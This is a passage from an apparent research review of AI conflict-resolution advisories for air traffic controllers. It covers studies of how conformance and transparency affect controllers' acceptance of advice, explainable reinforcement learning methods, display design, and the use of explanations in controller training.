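Traffic had nearly as large an effect as style. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. They disliked their colleagues' solutions in quiet traffic, with an average agreement score of −0.46, but in busy traffic the score was −0.01. This interaction was not statistically significant (p = .095). Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have fully evaluated the advisories.

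The experiment differed greatly from ordinary control work. All aircraft flew at one level, there was no wind, and traffic moved at four times its normal speed. Controllers gave instructions with a mouse instead of by radio. They averaged only 2.5 years of experience; three were still training for en-route work, and one worked in a tower. But each controller saw both kinds of advisory under the same conditions, so these limitations don't easily explain why they preferred their own solutions.

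### Why they rejected a quarter of their own solutions

All eight controllers interviewed in the Fennedy study said they would accept an advisory that matched their own assessment. In the simulation, however, the Irish controllers rejected 61 of the 256 advisories (23.8%) that presented their own solutions, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page on the follow-up project. The interviewees knew that the advisory matched, whereas the controllers in the simulator had to judge this for themselves.

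In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible explanations with fourteen Swedish controllers: inconsistency, a bias against machines, and a display that hid the reasons for the advice. The experiment used one conflict between aircraft on perpendicular tracks, similar to the one between A and B.

As for the first explanation, each controller resolved the same conflict four times without knowing it was the same one. Seven of the fourteen always turned their chosen aircraft behind the other, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. Most were therefore consistent in this choice, though they disagreed with one another. They were less consistent in the details, and only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time. Westin's thesis, which analyses these results together with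 those from Ireland, also finds that controllers were inconsistent about the exact size of a turn.

A controller might therefore send B behind A every time, but with a 10-degree turn on one day and a 15-degree turn on another. A replay of the larger turn could look wrong to that controller three weeks later. This seems the most plausible explanation for the rejections, although the follow-up did not directly test whether the less consistent controllers rejected more of their own solutions.

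To test for bias against machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, so there was no room for a difference in acceptance between the two sources. However, they rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, although the two sets were identical.

The display test, with nine trainees, compared the original diagram with a fuller version that showed safe combinations of heading and speed. The trainees found the reasoning behind a solution easier to understand with the fuller diagram, but they did not accept more advisories with it. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

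If controllers reject a quarter of their own solutions, as they did in the Irish study, a tool with a 75% acceptance rate may already be giving advice as good as theirs. But the 95% rate in Sweden shows how much acceptance depends on the group and the setting, so no single figure can serve as a target.

### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

MUFASA varied the advice but not the explanation. MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) varied both, and replaced the replays with advisories from computer models. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, two of whom were excluded because of faulty data. The remaining 18 in Italy had an average of 21 years in the job, and the 14 in Sweden had an average of 17.

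Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, six traffic situations repeated six times. The researchers then spent four to six weeks preparing three kinds of advisory:

- Personal advisories followed the controller's own habits. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but there were too few examples. They instead derived a personal model from the patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict.
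- Group advisories came from a neural network that learned from everyone's solutions, using images of the solution space diagram. It had 720 examples for the Italian trials and 1,296 for the Swedish ones, which included the Italian data.
- Optimised advisories ignored the controllers' habits. They came from a conventional algorithm that treats other aircraft as if they repelled the flight and its destination as if it attracted it. A reinforcement-learning agent adjusted the separation distance the algorithm aimed for and how far ahead it acted, so as to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

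The advisories could differ in which aircraft to turn, the direction, size and timing of the turn, and the distance at the CPA. Each appeared in one of three displays. The simplest, a black-box display, showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also included text explaining the solution and stating the target CPA.

In the main experiment, each controller saw two of the conflicts nine times, once for every combination of advisory and display. An automated agent handled routine instructions while the controller supervised. When an advisory appeared, the controller could accept it, adjust the heading by a few degrees, reverse the turn, or change the level instead. Only the Swedish version also allowed controllers to reject the advisory and work with the other aircraft.

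The researchers recorded this choice, the time it took, and how far the controller changed the advised separation. The simulator then paused while the controller rated their agreement with the advisory, how closely it matched their own solution, and how well they understood it. The controller also rated their workload at the end of each run.

| | Italy, tracks at 68° | Italy, tracks at 134° | Sweden, tracks at 68° | Sweden, tracks at 134° |
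|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target CPA of the optimised advisory | 6.6 NM | 7.7 NM | 10.7 NM | 10.5 NM |
| Agreement with the three kinds | Optimised highest | No main effect | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |
| Average change to the advised separation | Optimised 0.54 NM, group 1.52, personal 1.62 | No significant effect | Personal 0.70 NM, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 | Largest for optimised |

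Conformance affected how controllers responded, but not in a consistent direction. In the first Italian conflict, controllers preferred the optimised advisories and accepted them mostly unchanged, but in the second Swedish conflict they liked them least and often altered them. In the first Swedish conflict, they responded faster to personal advisories than to group ones.

The optimised advisories differed between the two countries because the researchers gave the agent different options. In Italy, they came about 20 seconds into the run and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees. In Sweden, they came after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most personal advisories, and were meant to produce a much larger separation. Controllers may have liked an early, modest turn whatever its origin, while a late advisory was more likely to come when they already had a plan. Comparing "personal" with "optimised"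 advisories therefore also means comparing early with late advice and small margins with large ones.

The personal advisories may not have closely matched how each controller solves conflicts. A few controllers always solved a repeated conflict the same way, but most varied the aircraft, the direction or the distance. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advisories as closer to their own solution than the advisories modelled on their own work. This result is consistent with the theory of conformance, since the controllers still preferred the advice they considered most like their own. But relying on perceived similarity makes the evidence weaker, because a controller who likes an advisory may well say "I would have done that". Ratings of similarity and agreement may therefore partly measure the same opinion.

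The displays had no main effect on any measure, so more information did not make controllers accept more advisories, agree with them more or respond faster overall. In the second Italian conflict, more information raised agreement with group advisories but lowered it for personal and optimised ones. The display seemed to make little difference to understanding. In the first conflict, a quarter of the ratings Swedish controllers gave the group advisories were at or below 3 on the six-point scale, with or without the diagram and text.

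The lack of a main effect doesn't show that explanations make no difference. With 14 or 18 people, a small effect could easily go unnoticed. The simulator also included a tool for checking separation, modelled on the one at the Maastricht control centre, so controllers may have been able to look up the predicted distance even with the black-box display. Each controller also saw each conflict nine times, so they had several chances to work out the reasons for themselves.

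### How a stated distance can lower acceptance

The MAHALO team expected controllers to respond better to advisories that came with more information, but where there were signs of an overall tendency, it was toward worse responses. Westin and colleagues think the text made it easier for controllers to compare the advisory's target CPA with the margin they normally prefer.

Suppose the software proposes "B, left 15 degrees" to a controller who usually leaves 7 or 8 NM between aircraft. If the display shows only the heading, the controller sees a reasonable turn that takes B behind A, and may accept it. If the display also shows that the turn will produce 10.5 NM of separation at the closest point of approach (CPA), the controller can see that a 10-degree turn would give 7.7 NM, which is enough by their own standard and makes the detour shorter. They reduce the turn, and the acceptance rate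 measured in the experiment falls.

A colleague who prefers at least 10 NM would do the opposite, accepting the 15-degree turn more confidently once the display confirmed the distance but enlarging a 10-degree turn on reading "7.7 NM". Because the same on-screen sentence raises one controller's acceptance and lowers the other's, the effects can cancel out in a mixed group, and transparency would appear to have no effect.

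To check this, the researchers split each group of controllers by how close their usual margin was to the optimised advisory's. In the second Italian conflict, with the text displayed, controllers with a similar margin typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 NM. In the second Swedish conflict, the median change was 1.05 NM for those with a similar margin and 3.24 NM for the others. With the text, controllers with a similar margin also accepted more advisories in the second Italian conflict and agreed with them more in the second Swedish one.

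These results fit the explanation well, but the researchers devised the split only after noticing that controllers' margins fell into two clusters. If they compared the groups on all seven measures, for both conflicts, both countries and all three displays, they made 84 comparisons, and about four of those would reach significance by chance. They report eleven significant differences. One was the opposite of what was expected, because in the first Italian conflict, controllers with a different margin agreed more with the black-box advisory. The pattern is probably real, but the sizes of the individual differences are unreliable.

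If the explanation is right, a fall in acceptance after adding the distance may be a good sign. The controller who trims the 15-degree turn has understood the advisory and improved it for their purposes. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that transparency can reduce acceptance while improving understanding, but it still considers the resulting separation sufficient information when time is short. That seems sensible, since one number is quick to read and lets the controller decide whether to change the turn.

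MAHALO supports the claim that controllers who already like an advisory gain little from more information about it. Its data do not fully support its stronger conclusion that the benefits are highest when conformance is high and transparency is low. The displays had no main effect, and Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice in one of the two conflicts.

### Matching advice may go unchecked

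High acceptance may also mean that controllers have stopped checking. In the Swedish study with 19 acceptances out of 20, two participants reported accepting advisories they disagreed with. One commented that there had been no reason to distrust the advisories. Faster responses to familiar solutions and higher acceptance in busy traffic could also be signs of less checking, but the advice may simply have been easy to judge or especially welcome.

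None of these experiments can show whether controllers still check advice that matches their own style, because the advisories were safe. The Swedish participants knew that every advisory would resolve the conflict, so accepting them all was reasonable. Researchers would have to include some wrong advisories in the controllers' own style and count how often controllers accept them.

The danger is greatest when the software repeats the controller's mistake. Suppose the controller plans to turn B left and has overlooked aircraft C just west of B's route. A tool that imitates this controller's usual turns without checking them against other traffic will propose the same turn. The match provides almost no independent evidence that the turn is safe, even though it looks like a second opinion. Westin warns in his thesis that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform,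 which he calls an ethical problem.

Imitating controllers also gives up some of the benefit of software, which can compare many more combinations of headings, levels and speeds in a few minutes than a person can, and sometimes finds a better one. Cocchioni and colleagues acknowledge that copying individual controllers could make the whole system less efficient. TAPAS participants also accepted solutions unlike their own, so a solution doesn't have to look familiar to be acceptable.

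One option is to let controllers adjust the advice instead of training the software to copy them. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend optimising the solution and adjusting it to the controller's preferences where feasible, with separation distance as a suitable setting. For A and B, a controller might ask for at least 7 NM of separation. Software that works in steps of 5 degrees would propose 10 degrees left, or 15 for a colleague who asks for 10 NM. The software would still choose which aircraft to turn and in which direction, and check the turn against C.

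The setting could show how much extra distance the larger margin adds. Suppose B holds its new heading until it is level with the crossing point, then returns to its route at the same angle. The 10-degree detour adds about 1.5 NM to the flight and the 15-degree detour about 3.4 NM, a difference of about 15 seconds. That hardly matters for one aircraft, but a control centre would still have to decide how much extra flying to accept for a controller's personal preference, and whether the setting should carry over to the next controller on shift.

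Tunable margins could preserve much of the software's ability to find better solutions. They would do less to prevent controllers from accepting advisories unchecked, and could make this more common, because an advisory that keeps exactly the distance a controller prefers gives them even less reason to check it. The tool would need a quick way to keep the controller checking, such as highlighting C whenever it limits the turn. MAHALO did not test adjustable settings, so the combined benefit is still hypothetical.

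In their follow-up to MUFASA, Westin and colleagues suggest a different compromise, in which a new tool first proposes solutions very close to the controller's own, then gradually introduces better ones as trust develops. This could overcome controllers' early distrust, which no explanation seemed able to do. But after months of advice that matched their plans, controllers would have learned that it needs little checking. The tool would then have to make it obvious when its advice began to differ from their plans, or they might accept an unfamiliar turn out of habit.

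## What to show when the advisory differs from the controller's plan

A controller might trim an advised 15-degree left turn for aircraft B to 10 degrees because passing 7.7 NM from aircraft A is enough. That is sensible if A is the only traffic that matters. But if aircraft C is at the same level, 60 NM north of the crossing point and 5.5 NM west of B's route, flying south at 480 knots, the 10-degree turn still clears A but takes B within 3.6 NM of C. The software advised 15 degrees to avoid that, and the controller can't see this reason on a screen that shows only "B, left 15 degrees".

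Controllers in the eleven-goal interviews had little use for reasons when they agreed with the advisory. When the advisory differs from the controller's plan, a reason could prevent a loss of separation, if the controller can understand it before the turn is due.

### What controllers want to know when they are surprised

Half of the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the AI. One would ask what it had seen, and another liked the idea of software that anticipates conflicts the controller can't see yet. The conflict with aircraft C is an example, because it arises only if B turns. B and C are still 108 NM apart, and if B flies straight on they will pass 5.5 NM from each other, so a detection tool would not flag them.

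Six of the eight also wanted to know why the software had given different advice for two similar conflicts. Some suspected that they had missed a difference between the conflicts. If B had met the same crossing traffic an hour earlier, without C, the software would have proposed 10 degrees. Pointing out C on the screen therefore answers both "why 15 this time?" and "why not 10?"

Weighing several aims is harder. One participant said a controller might have too many objectives to keep track of at once. Three said their acceptance would depend on, for example, whether the explanation made sense or whether they could think of something better. For B, the larger turn adds about 2 NM to the flight, and a controller who minds the extra distance needs to know what the turn achieves.

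Showing the reason for an advisory can also help the controller spot a mistake in it. In TAPAS, the software received new radar tracks and flight plans every 30 seconds, so if the controller has just told C to climb, the software may still be planning around C's old level. A controller who can see that the turn is larger because of C can disregard that reason and use 10 degrees. With a black-box display, the controller has to guess why the turn is larger.

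The participants' requests for the live display were modest. One wanted a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. Another wanted to see, with a single click, what would happen if they accepted the advisory. Participants also suggested using keywords instead of full sentences and letting controllers switch the explanations off. One preferred text or pictures to audio because controllers can mishear it.

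### How to identify C as the reason

Take a simple planner that tries turns for B in steps of 5 degrees. It picks the smallest turn that keeps B at least 5 NM from every other aircraft, and if a left and a right turn tie, it picks the one with the larger margin. The CPA formula, applied first to A and then to C, gives these distances:

| Instruction to B | Distance from A | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|
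| None | 2.2 NM | 5.5 NM |
| Left 5 degrees | 4.96 NM | 0.9 NM |
| Left 10 degrees | 7.7 NM | 3.6 NM |
| Left 15 degrees | 10.5 NM | 8.2 NM |
| Right 5 degrees | 0.6 NM | 10.1 NM |
| Right 10 degrees | 3.3 NM | 14.6 NM |
| Right 15 degrees | 6.0 NM | 19.1 NM |

Only the two 15-degree turns keep B clear of both A and C, and the planner proposes the left turn because it has the larger margin. Rerunning the planner with A and C removed one at a time shows why B has to turn that far. Without C, the planner proposes left 10, and without A, it proposes no turn. So A is the reason for turning B, and C is the reason the turn is 15 degrees instead of 10.

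The controller could read the result in about three seconds:

> B left 15 until past C. Left 10: 3.6 NM from C.

The words "until past C" are there because B passes A after 5.5 minutes and C only after 7.0. A controller who thinks the turn is needed only because of A might send B back towards its route after six minutes. If B returned at the same 15-degree angle, it would pass 4.0 NM from C. So even a controller who accepts the turn without question may need to know about C.

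The deletion test can miss the reasons for an advisory when two aircraft each rule out the same turn. If aircraft D follows 6 NM behind C on the same track, the 10-degree turn would take B within 3.6 NM of C and 4.1 NM of D. Deleting either one leaves the other in the way, so the planner still proposes 15 degrees and neither aircraft appears to be a reason. The software therefore has to delete pairs as well. With 12 other aircraft in the sector, that means 12 single deletions and 66 pairs.

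Computing time need not prevent this. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports a planner that finds a conflict-free path in 3.69 milliseconds on average in a Dutch sector, so 78 runs would take about 0.3 seconds. Other planners may be much slower. Some also search partly at random, so their advisory may change between two runs on identical traffic. Unless the software repeats the test, an aircraft that did not cause the change would then appear to be the cause.

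A contrastive message also needs to compare the advisory with the alternative the controller had in mind. Answering "Why not left 10?" is useless to someone who was planning a descent. Many controllers already have a what-if tool, and if the controller tries a descent there, the software can use that descent in the comparison. This would be better than assuming that the controller had in mind the smallest turn that clears the reported conflict with A.

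### Other content for the display

Screen space is limited, and the contrastive reason is one of several kinds of content that could fill it. The table gives an example of each for B's 15-degree turn. The numbers in the last two rows are invented.

| Content | What the controller would see |
|---|---|
| Predicted result | "A 10.5 NM, C 8.2 NM" |
| Relevant aircraft | Circles around A and C |
| Full plan | B's future track, with the left turn now and the return to its route after C |
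| Solution-space diagram | A ring around B with the unsafe headings shaded |
| Feature importance | "Position of C 40%, position of A 35%, speed of B 10%" |
| Reward-based reason | "Safety +30, distance −4" |

The predicted result takes the least effort to read. The software projects B along the advised heading and reports the distance at the CPA. This shows that the advised turn works, but not that the controller's own turn fails. Showing "A 10.5 NM" without C can even encourage the controller to trim the turn to 10 degrees, much as a stated distance seems to have done in MAHALO. The projection also shares its errors with the advisory. If the software has missed an instruction to C, the plan and the predicted result will agree even though both are wrong.

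Controllers can take in circles around the relevant aircraft at a glance, but what the circles show depends on how the software selects those aircraft. Hawk, the rule-based agent in Project Bluebird, marks any aircraft that risks a loss of separation with the one in question. Falcon, the optimising agent, first looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and notes which other aircraft are relevant to it. It then adds the aircraft relevant to those and plans for the whole group together. In heavy traffic, this could put circles around half the aircraft in the sector. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* therefore calls for experts to check the selection separately for each kind of agent.

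Software can also learn which aircraft to mark. In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a model on four months of tracks around Incheon airport in South Korea to predict where each aircraft would go. The model's *attention scores* control how much one aircraft's track contributes to the prediction for another. In their example, the score linking two arrivals rose sharply after one had taken a shortcut that put it ahead in the landing order. Chai and colleagues consider how to interpret these scores an open question. The scores are also part of a traffic prediction, so a high score doesn't prove that an aircraft limits the safe options.

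A full plan shows what happens after the first instruction, including the return to the route. Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent from *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, ties each step to a condition, such as two aircraft having passed each other, instead of a clock time. The plan for B then stays valid if the wind delays C. Showing full plans clutters the display, since every aircraft has a line and several action points. Mallard's designers propose to show controllers only the tracks, the instructions that are ready to issue and the conflict alerts, with the reasoning available on request. They have not yet tested this display with controllers.

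Even when an advisory shows a complete plan, the controller may not be able to tell the reason for it. Mallard also simulates 15 minutes in which nobody can reach the pilots by radio, and rejects a plan that would become unsafe. A controller might see a detour around empty airspace, with no sign that it protects against a radio failure.

The solution-space diagram, used in MUFASA and MAHALO, leaves the choice of heading to the controller. For each of the other aircraft, the software calculates which headings and speeds would bring B within 5 NM of it, and shades them. At B's present speed, A rules out every heading from 5 degrees left to 13 degrees right, and C rules out those from about 1 to 11 degrees left. The controller can see that 10 degrees left is inside the shading and 15 degrees left is outside. If both areas are the same colour, it isn't obvious which aircraft rules out a particular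 heading.

This kind of display is the closest to daily use. The Maastricht control centre, which handles upper airspace over part of north-western Europe, launched a tool based on it in March 2024 (TU Delft, 2024). Zou and colleagues describe two related displays. One draws the conflict zones along the aircraft's track. The other shades the points through which the aircraft can't safely detour, and so covers the return to the route, which the heading diagram leaves out. However, it allows only one detour point, so it can miss a better path in complicated traffic. Zou and colleagues report that controllers have found these displays helpful but have not necessarily found efficient solutions with them.

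Feature importance comes from machine learning. Software trained by reinforcement learning often estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after action a in situation s. A *saliency map* measures how much the highest estimate changes when one input changes slightly:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied this to a single simulated aircraft that had to fly around a circular no-fly zone. When the aircraft was close to the zone, the zone's coordinates had the tallest bars in the chart, which the researchers took as a sign of attention to safety. But the zone was always in the same place, so the network had no chance to learn what a different position would mean. The bars are therefore weak evidence of what it had learned about safety.

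A tall bar for C doesn't show a controller whether C is too close on the left or the right, now or later, and a saliency map for the best action doesn't compare it with the rejected one. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, also uses SHAP, which divides a result among its inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which they could be added. With C and D both blocking the 10-degree turn, each would receive 2.5 of the extra 5 degrees. This is fairer than the deletion test, which credits neither, but "C contributed 2.5 degrees" means little to a controller.

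Reward-based explanations suit the case with several aims. A single Q value mixes advantages and disadvantages, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out. Designers can instead split the reward into parts before training, so that the software learns a value for each part c, and then compare two actions part by part:

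Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this difference as one way to explain a choice between two actions. *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits a conflict-resolution agent's value into safety and progress towards the destination. For B, the comparison could show that the software accepted a longer flight to increase safety.

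Its weakness is that the units are arbitrary. Mehmeti and colleagues penalized their agent 200 points for entering the zone and 2 for each step away from the target, but another designer might have chosen 1,000 and 5, so "Safety +30" has no meaning outside such a scheme. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that explanations of this type need further steps before people can act on them. The obvious step for B is to translate the points into distances, such as "2 NM longer, 4.6 NM farther from C".

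### What controllers kept in the TAPAS trials

TAPAS gave controllers such information to work with. The trials covered two sectors above 34,500 feet in the Madrid control area, using recorded traffic from three days in the summer of 2019. A member of the team played the pilots. Valle and colleagues observed the controllers working at three levels of automation, gave them questionnaires and discussed the runs with them afterwards. They don't report how many controllers took part.

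The prototype first ran on a second screen. The team then moved it onto the radar screen, which the participants welcomed, since they did not want to look away from the traffic. A three-dimensional map of the conflict told them nothing that the radar screen didn't. They could hide columns of the conflict table, and thought they would mainly need five items:

- the call signs of the aircraft in conflict
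- the time until the conflict
- the distance at the CPA
- the best solution
- the point at which the aircraft should return to its planned route, or an alert when it gets there

The controllers preferred to see one solution, with the option to look for more, rather than the ranked list. They did not always agree with the ranking. They also wanted solutions to fit an aircraft's performance and plans, for example by descending a flight that was due to descend anyway. The software had been trained on sectors run by the Barcelona centre, not Madrid, which may explain some of the disagreement.

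The controllers tended to accept a proposal they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. Most said that with so little time, more information would not necessarily have improved the understanding they already had from experience. Valle and colleagues conclude that users need to trust the system more than they need explanations. In their view, users gain that trust when solutions work consistently and when they can see a solution's effect before deciding on it.

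The other half of TAPAS, on planning traffic flows a day ahead, partly supports this. Its software did have an explanation component, a decision tree trained to imitate the neural network, with arguments for each decision and for its alternatives. The participants considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access, and saw no operational use for some of the detail. They already trusted a Europe-wide program that assigns delays without explanation, because it resolves the overloads.

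The finding is better read as "these five items are usually enough" than as evidence that explanations are unnecessary. TAPAS did not compare controllers with and without explanations, so the conclusion rests on what participants said after using one display. That display already contained much of what this report counts as an explanation. A controller who can see "2.2 NM in 6.2 minutes" and "B left 15" knows why B must turn, even if Valle and colleagues call this transparency.

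The five items might not be enough when C is in the sector. They would describe the conflict between A and B, the 15-degree turn and the return to the route, but they would not explain the size of the turn, so the controller would have to spot C on the radar screen.

### What controllers learned from watching Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird showed the other traffic. Procter and colleagues put coloured circles around the relevant aircraft, drew Falcon's plans as lines and listed the latest instructions in a corner of the screen. Hawk has no such plans, so controllers had to infer its intentions from its earlier instructions.

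The circles helped the controllers find specific faults, such as the attention Hawk gave to an overtaking speed of 12 knots. At that rate, the gap shrinks by only 1 NM every five minutes, so they concluded that Hawk was too cautious about overtaking. A developer can act on this diagnosis, which nobody could have made from the instructions alone. Falcon's lines showed more information but took more effort to read, and one controller found them "a lot to interpret".

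However, the controllers did not come to trust the agents, and often judged that they fell short of good controlling. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn trust if it doesn't work as a competent controller would.

That distrust seems justified. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested both agents on exercises from the basic training course at NATS, which runs most British en-route control. Instructors watched three half-hour runs by each agent, and an assessor then graded the agent as if it were a trainee. Both agents failed on safety in January 2025. That August, a revised Hawk passed in planning, coordination and controlling but failed on safety again.

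The failures did not involve aircraft coming too close. NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe even if no further instruction follows. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation for Hawk, although aircraft never broke the separation minimum. These judgments seem to reflect more than one assessor's taste, because at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs by trainees and agents, and their agreement was fairly high (Kendall's W of 0.64, compared with 0.20 for the rankings of the eleven goals).

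Procter and colleagues do not say which versions of the agents their controllers watched. If those versions still had such faults, a display that made controllers trust them would have been a bad one.

### Whether the two studies conflict

TAPAS appears to have found explanations largely unnecessary, while Bluebird appears to have found them essential for trust. These findings differ partly because the participants had different roles. The TAPAS participants had to keep aircraft apart and could use only what they could read in seconds, while the Bluebird participants were only watching.

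The controllers in TAPAS and Bluebird were also judging different things. A TAPAS controller could accept an unfamiliar turn because it solved the conflict. The Bluebird controllers judged how an agent ran a whole sector, and they could count a turn against the agent as poor controlling even if it solved the conflict.

The TAPAS and Bluebird findings on trust largely agree. TAPAS participants wanted software that works reliably, and Bluebird's controllers did not trust agents that didn't work well enough, even though they could see much of the agents' reasoning. Both groups also complained about the same omission. Valle and colleagues warn that controllers lose confidence when a solution doesn't include the return to the flight plan, and Bluebird's controllers were baffled when Hawk failed to return a flight to its own navigation.

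The remaining disagreement is whether reliability alone is enough for controllers to trust a tool. If it is, they will come to trust a good tool that gives no reasons, as the flow managers trust their delay program. If they need to see its reasoning first, they won't, or will take much longer. Neither project can settle this, because neither tested reliable and unreliable versions of the same software, each with and without reasons. The delay program is also an imperfect comparison, because flow managers have hours to correct a poor decision about delays.

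### Fitting the reason into the time available

Aircraft C limits how long the controller can take over all of this. For each minute that B flies straight on while the controller thinks, B will pass 2.0 NM closer to C after the 15-degree turn. After a little more than a minute and a half, the turn no longer keeps them 5 NM apart. Reading the short message reduces the separation by about 0.1 NM, and the 19 seconds that participants needed to deal with an event in DLR's interface test would reduce it by 0.6 NM. The software also has to keep recalculating the message, because "left 15" is wrong two minutes later.

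This favours showing C without waiting for the controller to ask. A "Why?" button works well for people who know they are missing something, but the controller who trims the turn to 10 degrees thinks the reason is already clear and has no cause to press it. The display could circle C and show "left 10: 3.6 NM from C" automatically, but only when a third aircraft determines the advisory. Pressing the button could bring up the distances for the advised turn, the plan and the alternatives. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but it takes up little space and matches what both groups of controllers found useful.

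The message should appear next to a picture of the traffic. TAPAS participants wanted the information on the radar screen. DLR's participants preferred a separate display, but it also showed the radar picture. Both layouts let the controller connect the words to the aircraft without searching for a call sign.

Fennedy and colleagues go further and recommend a dialogue in which controllers ask follow-up questions, perhaps through a chat interface. That may suit quieter periods, but with 90 seconds left, typing a question and reading the reply would use up much of that time, and a spoken exchange would compete with pilots on the radio. Their other suggestion, a few fixed options for what to ask, is more practical. A controller could ask "Why not mine?", "What happens next?" or "What else is there?" with one press.

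The off switch should not hide everything. A controller who has seen fifty messages about aircraft they had already noticed will want to turn the messages off, and will then miss the one about C. The switch could remove the text and extra detail but leave the circle, which takes almost no reading. If controllers want to hide the circles too, the software is probably marking too many aircraft, as Hawk did with its 12-knot overtaking case, and developers should fix how it selects aircraft before they change the display.

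## Explanations during training

A controller with a minute and a half left to turn aircraft B has time to take in only a circle around aircraft C and perhaps one line of text. In a simulator, a trainee can spend half an hour on the same conflict. An instructor can pause the simulation so that the aircraft don't get closer while the trainee reads, and can run the conflict again with a different turn.

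Controllers also need more explanation during training. TAPAS found that interest in explanations fades after training, when controllers can rely on experience. Trainees don't have that experience yet, and veterans have none with a new tool. Fennedy and colleagues likewise conclude that explanations matter more before and after live work than during it. Studying the details in advance may also reduce what the live display has to show. For example, a controller who has seen in ten replays how a third aircraft enlarges a turn should need only the circle on the live display.

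The content of an explanation should depend on the purpose of the training. Trainees learning to control traffic need reasons for particular instructions. Anyone who will use the tool, however experienced, needs to see many cases, including ones it handled badly, to learn where it does well and where it fails. They also need evidence of how it performs, since that is mainly how they can decide how far to trust it.

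### How instructors explain traffic now

All eight controllers in the Fennedy study said explanations had been very important in their own training. They learned theory mostly from written material. In the simulator, instructors paused the session when a scenario became too complex, pointed at the radar screen and talked the trainee through it while watching the trainee's reactions. Trainees could also ask for a pause, and some listened to recordings of their own radio calls afterwards.

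Later in training, a trainee handles live traffic beside a licensed controller. One participant described instructors filling in a form, sometimes drawing the scenario on it, and then talking through their observations. The forms also recorded the trainee's progress. When traffic changed quickly, instructors spoke and pointed, because written instructions would have taken too long.

Some trainees learned best from comments on the spot, while others were too overwhelmed to take in much until the review. Some relied heavily on calculation early on to make up for their lack of experience, but others struggled with quick mental arithmetic and learned more from practice.

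Three of the eight participants said that each instructor explains the same scenario differently. Some rely on instinct and experience, others on figures. For aircraft A and B, one instructor might say "B is slower, put it behind", while another might say that B will reach the crossing point 24 seconds after A and that turning 10 degrees left gives 7.7 NM of separation. A beginner may not realise that these are the same solution. Experienced instructors can also find it hard to explain what they now do without thinking, which one participant compared to explaining how to walk.

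Software could give the figures the same way every time. It might also help trainees who are afraid to ask questions. One participant said that a trainee whose question seems foolish will "still be judged", and others may stay quiet to make a good impression. These trainees could ask the software privately, as long as the instructor isn't told who asked what. But software that only answers questions would miss the confused look that makes an instructor stop the exercise, so it seems better suited to supplementing the instructor's explanation than to replacing it.

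These are eight people's memories of being taught by humans, so they are only a rough guide to teaching with software. As Fennedy and colleagues note, trainees also rarely question an instructor's expertise, but they would have to develop that confidence in a new tool.

### Reasons that carry over to other traffic

Six of the eight wanted an explanation when learning from the AI. One gave the example of an aircraft that has to climb through three others approaching from different directions, and wanted to understand how the AI chose the headings. Another pointed out that a result might be due to one variable, another, or a combination, so nobody could learn the rule from the result alone.

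From "B, left 15 degrees", a trainee could conclude that right-angle crossings need 15 degrees, that the slower aircraft always goes behind, or that the software tends to leave wide margins. Running the conflict again without C reduces the advised turn to 10 degrees, which rules out the first conclusion. The trainee can then move C a few miles and predict the answer before the software gives it. This takes far longer than reading "left 10: 3.6 NM from C", but it teaches something the trainee can use in other traffic.

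Participants wanted such detail in radar playbacks, where they could see the traffic that led to the decision. One said that an instruction to turn left or right is "very hard to imagine" without a picture.

### Mallard's replay

The most detailed design for this kind of review is for Mallard, the Bluebird agent that *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* introduced in January 2026. Mallard plans with explicit rules, so the replay can show the actual steps of its search.

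Mallard first classifies a conflict by the aircraft's vertical movement (four combinations), the angle between their tracks (head-on, crossing or parallel) and their relative speed (similar, or one of the two faster). That makes 36 classes, each with a ranked list of strategies. For one aircraft catching up with another, speed control or a temporary sideways offset comes first. Mallard then does the following:

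1. It finds the instruction in each aircraft's plan that leads to the conflict.
2. It replaces that part of the plan with the highest-ranked strategy and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. It simulates the whole sector again. If the change has caused another conflict, it tries to resolve that one too.
4. If three successive resolutions don't produce a safe plan for everyone, it undoes the latest change and tries the next strategy on the list.

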